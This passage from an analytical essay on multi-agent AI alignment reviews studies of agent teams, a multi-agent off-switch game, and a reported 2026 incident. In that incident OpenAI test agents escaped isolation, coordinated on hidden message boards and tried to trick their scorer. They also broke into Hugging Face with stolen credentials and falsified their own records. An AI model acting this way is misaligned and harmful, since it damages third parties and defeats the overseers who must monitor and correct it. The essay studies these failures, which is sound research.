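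Suppose an agent gains 10 by colluding with a rival and the monitor catches it a quarter of the time. The fine must exceed 40 to make collusion unprofitable on average. If the agents learn to hide their signals in ordinary prices and the monitor catches only one case in twenty, the fine must exceed 200. Pierucci and colleagues consider hidden communication a serious possibility, so their proposal depends heavily on how good the monitoring is.

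*Institutional AI* only partly fits the fourth view, because it also predicts that single models will develop hidden goals. Its approach seems most promising where someone already runs the market and can exclude agents that break the rules. It is harder to apply to a whole economy, because the state would have to enforce the rules and, according to Kulveit and colleagues, may itself be losing its reasons to serve people.

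### Verdicts on the team, the swarm and the market

On this view, an assessment of a team should start with the pressure on its operator. Even if the three AI reviewers are honest and their voting rule is sound, the operator may drop one of their checks because a rival releases its software faster. Neither replacing the reviewers nor deciding whether they form an agent would relieve that pressure.

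The swarm of fifty coding agents could become dangerous without any agent leading it. Suppose the company rewards agents for the number of bugs they mark as fixed, and one of them leaves a note in a shared file on how to pass the tests without fixing anything. Others use the trick, and new agents learn it from the file even after the company has replaced the one that wrote it. The company should change what it rewards and clean up the file before it looks for a ringleader. If the agents then work together to restore the trick by other means, the swarm has become more like a single agent.

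A market is the clearest case of a population that could cause a catastrophe without being an agent. Every trader could pass its safety tests, and the market could still reward the traders that do the most harm. A regulator would have to change the rules or the prices so that harming people is no longer profitable, and persuade other countries to do the same before the trade moves there.

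## Aligned members and misaligned groups

If alignment composes, every misaligned group has at least one misaligned member, and a developer can make a population safe by testing its members one at a time. Individualists would benefit most if this were true. On the other three views, a group could be misaligned even though every member would pass its tests. The example of the three reviewers is one reason to doubt that alignment composes, because under their voting rule they could release a change that all three would have blocked.

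Agents that are provably safe alone can, at least in principle, be unsafe together, as Franco and Gershenson (2026) argue in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. Suppose a writer agent produces programs but never runs any, and a runner agent runs whatever it finds in a certain folder. Each is harmless alone if nobody else runs the writer's programs or puts anything in the runner's folder. But if the writer saves its programs in that folder, the runner may run something dangerous.

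Franco and Gershenson also prove that no algorithm can tell, for every agent, whether it will ever run a dangerous program. One of their agents runs an ordinary program and, if that program finishes, starts a dangerous one. Predicting what this agent will do requires knowing whether the ordinary program ever finishes, which no algorithm can determine for every program. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how often real teams go wrong.

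### Teams against single agents

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of agents with a single agent running the same model, using 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicts with ethics.

Ten of the tasks are client requests to a simulated consultancy, each modelled on a case in which a US federal agency took action against a company. Managers, specialists and interns email each other, and a communication director writes the final proposal. The single agent gets the same request and a list of the roles, and has to simulate a discussion among them before it writes its proposal. This makes it less likely that role-play alone explains any difference between the single agent and the group.

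In one scenario, a bank wants to increase its lending profits by 25% within 18 months. It mentions that its most profitable customers include low-income households and some minorities, who often extend their loans and pay late fees. A single agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target these customers and proposed programmes to improve their finances. A team of agents running the same model proposed finding them by postcode, offering them repeated refinancing and keeping records that would help the bank defend itself to regulators.

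Seven models from different developers graded every proposal on two 7-point scales. For business value, they used criteria from consulting competitions, such as whether the proposal addresses the client's problem and how much money it saves. For ethics, they used eight criteria adapted from the published constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude. The ethics score therefore measures adherence to Anthropic's specification, and Shen and colleagues don't claim that it measures ethics more broadly.

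In the other two tasks, a software team builds a program. A project manager divides up the work, and coding agents approve each other's contributions. The first program recommends 50 news articles from a collection and is meant to get as many views as possible. False articles in the collection tend to attract more views, and the ethics score depends on how many of the 50 are false. The second program decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one, and the ethics score depends on how many cases the program misses. Shen and colleagues could score these tasks without graders by running the finished programs on new data.

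On average, teams running Opus 4.1 did better on the business goals and worse on ethics than single agents. In the consultancy, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher on the ethics scale. Part of this gap came from refusals, which get nearly full marks for ethics and are more common with single agents. Without refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points, or 78% of the original.

Human raters also scored single agents higher than teams, with averages of 0.72 and 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the AI graders. They judged 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them, and had to consider what would happen if a company carried out the plan, so cautious wording earned no credit. Only one crowdworker rated each proposal, and the human scores correlated only moderately with the AI graders' (0.57). The direction of the gap therefore seems well supported,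 but its exact size is less certain.

### How a team loses sight of a constraint

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out what had gone wrong. A single agent always saw the whole problem, but a group divided the work. Agents with broad roles often raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, did them without considering who might be hurt.

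Concerns also failed to spread. In the consultancy, some agents ignored emails from colleagues who objected and then stopped writing to them, so the communication director heard mainly from agents who were willing to go ahead. Other agents tried to help by adding caveats to an unethical plan, whereas a single agent would have looked for a different one.

In the software team, agents approved each other's work too readily. One had written a fairly balanced algorithm for recommending news, but approved a colleague's strategy that maximised misinformation. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the new code without checking whether it conflicted with their own.

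In another run, one agent wrote in the documentation that the program would minimise misinformation, while a different agent wrote code that ranked false articles higher, so 88% of the recommended articles were false, compared with 20% for the single agent. This looks more like a mistake than a decision to put views before truth, since neither agent could see that the other's work contradicted its own. Some alignment failures in teams may therefore come from a lack of competence.

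The transcripts suggest these causes but can't establish them, because Shen and colleagues didn't vary each one separately. A small, informal simulation in Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* provides similar evidence. Five agents run a company that has had an outage at a medical client. Each describes the cause in terms that suit its own job, and later agents build on those descriptions. The billing system ends up with its outage clock stopped, although the outage lasted long enough for the client to be due a review and a credit. All five agents see the decisive evidence in the fifth round but leave the record uncorrected, a mistake that a single agent doesn't make.

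The experimenter tried several scenarios before finding one that produced the effect, so the simulation doesn't show how common the effect is. In one of the failed attempts, all the agents could read the same lasting memo. They behaved like a group editing one note, and the test became too easy. A shared record may therefore prevent some of these failures.

### What narrowed the gap and what didn't

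Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents each. Some were hierarchical, some were flat and some had a central hub, but this structure made little difference. The number of agents prompted to ignore ethics mattered most.

Shen and colleagues say that simple review didn't close the gap either. They describe no separate experiment on this, but the software team already required a colleague's approval for each piece of work and still did worse than the single agent.

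Switching to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, helped much more. The table shows how far teams fell below single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In the consultancy and sepsis tasks, teams scored better with the new model, while single agents scored about the same as before. In the news task, both improved by the same amount, so the gap between them did not change. Despite the better averages, a few Opus 4.5 teams still produced very unethical proposals in two consultancy scenarios, one about a car plant and one about election sentiment.

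Claude Sonnet 4 had a similar gap to Opus 4.1, but the two OpenAI models showed no general gap. With GPT-4.1, single agents already scored low on ethics, so teams could not score much lower. GPT-5-mini's agents often failed to send emails in the right format, and its teams also did worse on business. Shen and colleagues graded the GPT models against OpenAI's own published specification as well, and again found differences in only some scenarios. The OpenAI results are not good evidence that aligned agents form aligned teams, because a fair test needs a single agent that behaves well and a team that can do the job. All five models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

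*Aligning AI Teams* (2026) follows up this work by investigating what causes the gap and how to make teams behave like the single agent. It warns that an operator can't forecast a team's behaviour from tests of one agent, and that the size of the gap on one task doesn't reliably predict its size on others.

### Agents that would each accept correction

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (2026) that a group of corrigible agents can be incorrigible, even if none of them makes a mistake or forgets the goal.

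They build on a 2017 model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which an agent can act, ask a human first, or switch itself off. The agent is unsure how valuable the action would be. The human knows its value but sometimes makes the wrong choice. If the action is worth *u*, the human approves it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*u*/β)), where a higher β means more mistakes. With β = 1, the human approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time.

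Asking gives the human a chance to block a harmful action, but the human may also block a good one. Agrawal and colleagues show that when the agent's beliefs about *u* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the agent will ask if and only if |μ| ≤ σ²/2β. An agent that is confident enough will act or switch itself off without asking. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) similarly found that an agent defending against an attacker typically became more likely to ask for help as it became less sure which game it was playing.

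Now suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. If only one campaign runs, it gets the whole budget. If both run, they split it 40/60, so the joint profit is 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, with a variance of 1. With β = 1, the expected payoffs are as follows, with agent 1's estimate first:

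| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 asks** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 scraps its campaign** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 scraps its campaign, agent 1 prefers to ask, because 0.49 is more than 0.48. Agent 2 likewise prefers to ask if agent 1 scraps its campaign, so both agents are corrigible when tested alone. But if agent 2 launches, agent 1 expects to lose 0.10 by launching too and 0.18 by asking. Agent 2 also does better by launching if agent 1 launches. Both agents launch without asking in the only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither agent gains by changing its choice alone.

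This is because agent 2's launch changes agent 1's choice. Alone, agent 1 compared its own campaign with no campaign. Now it compares both campaigns with agent 2's alone. The difference is 0.4(*u*₁ − *u*₂), which agent 1 expects to be 0.384, with a variance of 0.32. It would ask the manager only if the expected difference were no more than 0.16. Agent 1 isn't very sure that its campaign is good, but it is fairly sure that adding it to agent 2's would be an improvement, so it doesn't want to risk a mistake by the manager.

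Corrigibility does compose if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. Whatever the other agent does then adds the same amount to each of an agent's options, so its preference for asking stays the same. But a small departure from additivity can be enough to change that preference, even when the agents agree about everything. Suppose both agents expect each campaign to be worth 0.4 on its own, and running both adds a bonus of 0.15. Each agent would ask if it were alone, since 0.4 is below the limit of 0.5. If the other agent launches, its own campaign is worth 0.55, so it launches too.

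The model is a simplification in which agents choose at the same time, can't talk to each other and don't learn from what others do. The result also depends on the agents expecting the human manager to make mistakes, because an infallible manager would never choose worse than they would. And the definition of incorrigibility includes agents that switch themselves off without asking, which is usually much less worrying than acting without permission.

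### Is the group bad, or do its members behave worse in company?

These results could mean that the group is misaligned although its members are aligned, or that each member behaves worse in a group.

In the advertising example, the agents have the same goals and beliefs whether they are alone or together. An individualist could say that their readiness to bypass the manager, like deference to peers, is a disposition that tests of a single agent miss. But if we call an agent aligned only when it would behave well in every possible group, alignment composes almost by definition. The developer would then have to test agents in groups to find out whether they are aligned, and composition was supposed to make those tests unnecessary.

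Each reading fits some of what Shen and colleagues found. An agent that objects to a lending plan behaves well, and the fault lies in how the other agents route their messages. A reviewer that approves a strategy worse than its own is probably behaving worse than it would alone. The comparison with a single agent can't separate these effects because the single agent, unlike a team member, both sees the whole problem and works alone.

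An experiment could vary these one at a time by giving the same model either the whole problem or only one subtask, and either mentioning colleagues or not. If an agent that has only a subtask ignores ethics even when nobody mentions colleagues, the cause is how the team divides its work. The operator could then try writing the constraint into every subtask. If an agent that sees the whole problem behaves worse once it hears that others will review its work, the model has a bad disposition that appears only when it believes it is working with others, and the developer should change its training. Researchers could also combine the results of subtasks done in isolation and compare them with the work of a real team. If the real team did worse, the messages between its members would be part of the cause.

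*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) compares groups of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents with a visible leader, a hidden orchestrator or no leader. Since every agent runs the same model, any difference between the groups must come from how they are organised. But the paper doesn't test agents working alone, so we can't tell whether joining a group made them behave worse.

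The results for Opus 4.5 partly support the individualist, because replacing the model nearly removed the gap in two settings without changing the organisation. But we don't know why this worked. The new model may be less deferential, or it may be better at passing on constraints when it divides up a task.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) proves that responsibility gaps like those List describes are unavoidable in groups of humans and AI agents whose combined autonomy exceeds a threshold. The proof assumes that only those who causally affected an outcome can be responsible for it, and that each member's share of the responsibility is limited by what they could have known. For example, if a group has three members and each can bear at most 30% of the responsibility, at least 10% belongs to nobody. A defender of composition could reply that the result is about blame, and that an engineer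 may still find a member whose replacement would have prevented the harm.

### The case for many limited agents

Some researchers think that groups could be easier to keep safe than one large system. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues) proposes building systems out of agents with deliberately limited abilities, information and permissions. A developer can check each agent against a narrow list of what it may read, which tools it may use and what it may produce. This should be easier than checking everything a large general model might do. People can also use the messages between agents to log, inspect and stop what the system is doing.

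For example, a company's assistant is vulnerable if a single agent can read private data, browse untrusted websites and send messages to outsiders. Instructions on a malicious web page could lead it to send the data out. The company could divide these permissions among several agents, so that the one reading the web page can't access the data. Hyland and colleagues also expect limited agents to be less capable of scheming or hiding their goals.

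They accept that the behaviour of the whole may be hard to predict, and that an orchestrator with access to everything would bring back the risks of a single large system. They hope to move the risks of AI agents to areas where people have more experience, such as the design of institutions, but don't claim to remove those risks.

Dividing work in the way they recommend also seems to have made Shen and colleagues' teams less ethical, because an agent that sees only a small part of a plan has less reason to object to it. Anderson reports that a hacking group has already exploited this by using Claude to divide a cyber-espionage campaign into subtasks that looked harmless, and then having other Claude agents carry them out.

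But Shen and colleagues didn't test the kind of system Hyland and colleagues have in mind. Their teams were copies of a general model, and no separate monitor compared the finished work with the original constraints. Hyland and colleagues offer arguments and a research agenda but no experiment. A fairer test would give the same 12 tasks to a team with strict permissions and a checker that sees the whole brief and the final product but does none of the work. Limits on each agent seem most promising against harms that require access, such as stealing data. They would probably do less against a predatory lending plan, because each part of it can look like ordinary office work.

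Operators need to test the whole group. In a blog post about their experiments, Shen and colleagues conclude that safety results for single agents don't show that a team is safe. An operator could give a team and a single agent the same tasks, check what happens to each objection an agent raises, and look at the worst runs as well as the average.

Shen and colleagues' teams all had a common goal, and Agrawal and colleagues' theorems assume that every agent receives the same payoff, so the results apply most directly to teams and much less to swarms or markets. In an earlier version of their paper, Agrawal and colleagues give an example without a common payoff, in which two countries' cyber-defence systems detect the same threat. If both systems ask their governments before responding, each country gets a payoff of 6. If both act at once, each gets 3, and if only one acts, its country gets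 4 and the other gets 2. Both asking is an equilibrium, but so is both acting, because a system that expects the other to act does better by acting too. A company whose agents were in the worse equilibrium could order them all to ask first, but nobody has that authority over both countries.

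## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had its own task and was supposed to work alone. Some bypassed their isolation and began leaving messages for one another, and several hundred then broke into Hugging Face's systems. As with the swarm of fifty coding agents, nobody had told them to form a group.

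The fullest accounts are two reports from August 2026. One is OpenAI's own technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what three outside researchers found when OpenAI let them examine its records. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

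### From a request for help to an attack

Many ExploitGym tasks seem impossible to solve in the way the instructions require. In OpenAI's evaluations, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on what became the main message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

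At first, most agents wanted help with their own tasks. Soon they were also looking for a general way to trick the scorer, the program that marks the test, which would let any of them pass. Some thought Hugging Face might hold information about how the scorer worked. When one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and another confirmed it, hundreds stopped what they were doing and joined in. About 700 agents took part in total, including over 90% of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours.

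As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the agents had still not found a general way to trick the scorer by 13 July. The agents also believed that the scorer would check how each of them had obtained its answer, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

### Roles, rules and quarrels

On 9 July, a new agent with the same task as the board's founder asked for the founder's notes. It had a much larger budget, so it could work for longer. The founder handed over its research, and the new agent became the main organiser. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, though its share fell from about 20% at the start to about 5% by 11 July. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work on. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the organiser. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face. The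 organiser seems to have stopped pursuing Hugging Face when its own enquiries there led nowhere.

The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. An agent could write HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, or VETO to block a proposal, and some shared files had an "owner". In one team, a file disappeared and its owner didn't respond. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because only the owner was supposed to make changes. It looked at what the team had done in an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later came back and thanked it.

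Another agent asked the board for consent to email a researcher and request access to a private dataset. A second agent vetoed this because it would amount to manipulating a real person, and the first agent complied. Both were probably involved in the hacking at the time.

The rules often failed. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead with a risky proposal. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite its HOLD, suspected a reckless or malicious agent, and decided to reverse the change. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action, some agents began cryptographically signing their messages so that others could check who had written them. At least one agent then acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

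Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One declined to take part because it considered the attack malicious. Another refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that had thought about alerting a human, none of which did so. Some agents instead took their concerns to the board, as if it were the proper authority.

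### Risking a task for the rest

The agents called themselves a "collective" and wrote about helping their "peers". This language is weak evidence of a group goal, and weaker than the agents' actions, because a language model could easily have picked it up from stories about swarms.

Some of the agents' experiments were likely to make the agent that ran them fail its own task, and only the other agents would learn the result. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. Several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs.

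One agent promised to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that the volunteer had already ruined its own chance of passing, while the result could "save hundreds". The volunteer seems to have reluctantly decided that fairness required it to run the experiment, but Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it did. A different agent, which had a very large budget left, gave in to similar pressure after reasoning that its own prospects were perhaps "already near zero".

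Agents with such poor prospects had little to lose. Suppose an agent gives itself a 2% chance of passing and thinks its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. It gives up 0.02 expected passes so that its peers can gain 3. The experiment is worthwhile even if the agent cares about another agent's success only 1% as much as its own. With a 50% chance of passing, it would have to care at least one-sixth as much about another agent's success as about its own.

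A weak wish to help others would be enough for the agents that the recruiters approached to make these sacrifices, so the sacrifices don't require a goal that belongs to the group. But a single agent in control of the whole group would have picked the same volunteers, because losing them would have harmed it least, so we can't tell from the choice of volunteers which explanation is right.

One case does support the idea of a weak wish, because the agent still put its own result first when it had something to lose. This agent was the first to propose a certain kind of risky experiment. It prepared one itself, but called it off minutes before finishing because the risk to its own task seemed too high.

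### How reliable the evidence is

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts. Most were very long, and many ran to millions of words or word fragments. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. It also left out a later breach of OpenAI's own systems.

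The investigators couldn't read so much material themselves, so they left most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the incident. These agents made mistakes and often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues worry that the summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the activity was. Such a bias would especially affect judgments about group agency, because it would make a disorganised crowd look more like one agent. The investigators also had little time to read the results of two searches directly relevant to group agency, one for large joint projects and one for team structures.

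The transcripts are not fully reliable either. In at least 96 of them, about 7%, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out having missed better forgeries.

These problems affect some findings more than others. The investigators used simple text searches to find the agents on the board and count their messages, so those figures are fairly reliable. The estimate that 700 joined the attack depends on an AI classifier. The accounts of why agents acted are the least certain, because they rely on what those agents wrote in their reasoning and on excerpts that AI agents picked out.

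### Was the board a group agent?

List and Pettit would ask whether the board had a way of forming judgments and keeping them consistent. There is some evidence that its members could correct a shared mistake. Their working environments sometimes restarted without warning, and an early theory was that a shortage of memory caused this. The theory lost support after other agents reported restarts it couldn't explain, and one agent built a monitoring system to collect better data for everyone. But scientists who read each other's papers also correct mistakes this way without forming a group agent. The board had no procedure for turning its members' judgments into a judgment of the board as a whole.

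The agents kept some of their conventions when the membership changed. Wijk and colleagues note that a later wave of agents rediscovered the board after 13 July and adopted the practice of signing messages. The founder's handover to its successor also resembles how a company continues after its staff leave. Other agents led the attack, so the board was not a front for the coordinator.

However, the rules mostly governed who could touch what, and agents could ignore them. The members held one another to promises, but there is no sign that they ever made one to an outsider as a group. The small team with the missing file is a better candidate for a group agent than the board as a whole, because it had roles, a precedent and a way to decide in the owner's absence. But it would be a very simple group agent, and it might have lasted only a few days.

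On the predictive view, we should ask how well we could have predicted events by treating the board as one agent that wanted a general way to pass the test. We would have expected its members to move to whatever looked most promising, as they did on 11 July, when about 60% of the messages and files concerned Hugging Face. We would also have expected them to give up the least valuable members first. But we wouldn't have expected one part of the group to overwrite another's work.

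A model of many separate test-takers might explain what happened equally well. If each agent wanted to pass the test and had read the same exciting news, they would all turn to Hugging Face at about the same time without a common plan. The two models lead to different predictions about what would happen if somebody interfered with the group.

Such an interference happened by accident early on 12 July, when many agents stopped at once. The investigators don't know why. The agents that stopped included all eleven that the AI analysis had ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack. If the board had been a single agent with a stable plan, other agents should have taken over those roles. Instead, work on Hugging Face fell sharply. On 13 July, another agent became an important coordinator, and the remaining agents put much of their effort into an earlier project.

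This is hard to interpret, because many ordinary members also disappeared and the attack had produced little of use to them. A proper experiment would remove only the coordinators and test whether the others replaced them. Researchers would probably have to use a different model, since OpenAI has deactivated the one mainly responsible and restricted access to it.

Bratman's account of shared intention fits the smaller teams well. Their members could read each other's messages, divided the work so that their plans fitted together, and adjusted when one dropped out. It is less certain that they met his condition of interdependence, because some agents might have carried on alone. His account was never meant for a group of 700, and many agents joined the attack without working out who else was involved or what they would gain.

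The agents complained about a broken promise or an ignored HOLD as though others owed them something, rather than just regretting it. Gilbert would expect this of people who are jointly committed. But a complaint is easier to imitate than a sacrifice, and the agents may only have imitated how human colleagues talk.

Individualists can point out that nearly all the agents ran on one model. Some apparently independent inventions support their view that the copies shared a disposition. The agent that founded the main message board did not know that another had already existed for about five hours. Two agents also seem to have come up with personal mailboxes independently. Wijk and colleagues suggest that agents may have understood very terse messages, which seemed to lack any context, because they were copies of the same or similar models with similar tasks.

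A shared disposition can explain why so many agents were ready to join an attack, but not why they attacked Hugging Face or why most of them began on 11 July. To explain those, we need to know what one agent posted on the board and which agents read it. The agent that declined to take part probably ran on the same model as the others, so the disposition didn't always produce the same decision.

### Explanations that don't need a group goal

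The simplest explanation is that each agent wanted to pass its own test. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest period for recruitment looked for the motives in their reasoning. An agent could have several:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
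| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined for reasons connected with passing the test, and only about a fifth expressed a wish to help. Self-interest would then explain most of the attack, but not why agents volunteered for experiments whose results they would never see, or passed on their notes when their own runs were about to end.

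Training to cooperate could fill this gap. OpenAI trains its models to divide up work and exchange information through an official collaboration tool. It believes some of them generalised from this and began looking for other agents even when the tool was switched off. Its review of one training run found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, became much more common. Training had also sometimes rewarded agents for solving a task by breaking into parts of the system they were not meant to use.

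The group therefore formed spontaneously only in a limited sense. Nobody told these agents to work together, but OpenAI had trained their model to find cooperation useful. Wijk and colleagues point out that agents may also have treated requests on the board as instructions. If so, some of what looks like devotion to the group was agents following instructions from the wrong source.

A third possibility is that agents imitated each other. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued, citing "task impossible, peers doing it". OpenAI also lists messages from peers among the causes of the incident. It is hard to say how many agents were imitating others, because the analysis of motives had no category for imitation. The participation rate of over 90% doesn't answer this either, since agents read about the opportunity and saw others taking it at nearly the same time. An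 experiment could try to distinguish these influences by showing some agents only the technical discovery and also telling others that hundreds of agents had already joined.

These explanations are compatible, and together they account for most of what the agents did without assuming that the group was itself an agent. The group still mattered, because a lone agent would have had no peers to help or copy. Without being instructed to, agents also came to share the goal of finding a way for all the others to pass, and some worked on it when it could no longer benefit them. But agents can share a goal without forming a larger agent that has it, and nothing in the two reports requires assuming that they did.

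OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. This leaves open whether the problem was in the individual agents or in the group. Anderson suggests that contact with the swarm may have made each agent more misaligned, or that the swarm may itself have been an agent that was less aligned than its members. He thinks these two readings overlap. The second resembles Shen and colleagues' finding that teams of agents behaved worse than single agents.

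The first reading has better support. In their reasoning, agents cited their peers as a justification, although such reasoning may not reveal the real cause. To support the second, we would need to show that the swarm had a goal we couldn't trace to its members, and the wish to pass a test is easy to trace to them.

The readings also suggest different remedies. If contact made the agents worse, developers could train them to resist peer pressure, whereas if the swarm was the misaligned agent, it would be more important to keep such groups from forming or to break them up. OpenAI reports that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software that ordinary users get. This suggests that changing each agent's circumstances can help a lot, whichever reading is correct, because a group can hardly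 form if very few agents look for one.

### Do swarms become more ambitious?

Anderson also argues that rogue swarms will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents they form from. His argument loosely follows a post by Hu and Mallen on how swarms of agents could indirectly lead to a takeover. It has three parts:

- Formation: an agent with an ambitious goal needs more resources and is less likely to succeed alone, so it has more reason to recruit others.
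- Drift: if agents in a swarm occasionally acquire new goals, the more ambitious ones will make them seek more influence, and those goals will spread further.
- Selection: if developers or accidents destroy some swarms, the survivors will tend to be the more persistent and better hidden ones, which Anderson expects to be more ambitious too.

Anderson admits that the Hugging Face incident is mixed evidence for this, but expects these effects to get stronger as agents become more capable.

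The incident fits the first part only loosely. As Anderson says, the agents looked for others after getting stuck. But many were stuck because their tasks were broken, and an agent with an impossible task needs help even if its goal is modest. Anderson expects more capable agents to get stuck mainly on their most ambitious goals, but that will be true only if developers get better at removing impossible tasks.

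Anderson concedes that the swarm did not drift in the way he predicts, because it stayed focused on the unambitious goal of getting through a cybersecurity test. But the agents became willing to go further to reach that goal. Within three days they went from asking for ideas to attacking another company, and two thirds of the agents in the analysis of motives were interested in gaining infrastructure or credentials more generally. This is worrying even if their final goal never changed. It differs from drift because agents can adopt more extreme means without acquiring a new goal.

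On the other hand, ambitious plans may be easier to block, because they need help from more agents and so give more of them a chance to object, as with the veto on emailing a researcher. The other agents didn't veto the attack itself, though, so this would be a poor safeguard.

As an example of selection, Anderson points out that OpenAI wiped an earlier message board on 6 July without realising what it was, and agents built the main board two days later. But the wipe erased all the earlier messages, and OpenAI launched the agents in question afterwards. The model survived the wipe, though the old swarm did not, and OpenAI had trained that model during a period when agents had access to such a board.

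If selection works, it may therefore work mainly through training. Anderson expects accounts of the incident to end up in the training data of later models, where they could make swarms slightly more likely, but he doesn't expect a large effect unless such incidents recur. He also predicts that surviving swarms will be more covert. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often tried to fool automated checks but only rarely reasoned about hiding from humans.

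On 19 July, agents running on a different internal OpenAI model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of part of OpenAI's systems. In September, Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, discussed the discovery of another message board used by OpenAI agents. Clark thinks more capable agents will increasingly create such channels and form an "ad hoc collective", which could make it easier for them to develop misaligned goals of their own.

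Another board makes it more likely that agents will keep finding ways to communicate, but it doesn't show whether their goals become more ambitious once they do. To find out, researchers would have to follow several swarms and compare the agents' goals at the beginning and end.

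## Populations with no common goal

Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face had the same kind of goal, which was to pass a test. Agents in a market want different things, yet markets can look as if they have a goal. For example, prices often return to their old level after a shock. Drivers who care only about their own journey similarly spread out over the available roads as if someone had directed them. Game theory explains exactly how some of this happens.

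### A quantity that no agent cares about

Suppose ten AI agents each choose between two online services. If *x* agents choose service A, each of them waits *x* minutes. Service B always takes 10 minutes. Each agent only wants to keep its own wait short.

If eight agents use A, either of the two at B can cut its wait from 10 minutes to 9 by switching. Once nine use A, the last agent will wait 10 minutes wherever it goes. The agents' choices therefore settle at *x* = 9 or *x* = 10. These are also the two values that minimise

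P(*x*) = *x*(*x* + 1)/2 + 10(10 − *x*).

P is 55 at *x* = 9 and *x* = 10, 56 at *x* = 8 and 65 at *x* = 5. No agent has P as a goal or needs any information about it. But if *x* agents use A and another moves there from B, P changes by (*x* + 1) − 10, which is exactly the change in that agent's wait. Every move that shortens the mover's wait therefore lowers P by the same amount. Ten agents can divide themselves between two services in only finitely many ways, so these moves must eventually stop.

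Monderer and Shapley (1996) studied games with such a function, which they called potential games. Yildiz (2024) explains in *Potential Games* that these include every congestion game, in which the payoff from using a resource depends only on how many others use it.

An outcome with a low P can be worse for the agents than one with a higher P. Their total wait is *x*² + 10(10 − *x*) minutes, which is 91 or 100 where they settle but only 75 if five use each service. At *x* = 5, half the agents wait half as long as they would at *x* = 10 and nobody waits longer, yet P is higher.

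On the predictive view, the ten agents look like one agent that wants to keep P low. If an operator bars one of them from A, the other nine stay there and P remains at its minimum. But the payoff shared by the two agents stuck with the old file format is also a potential function, and they can settle at the lower of its two peaks, while a single agent would choose the higher one. So having a potential function is not enough to make a group predictable as an agent.

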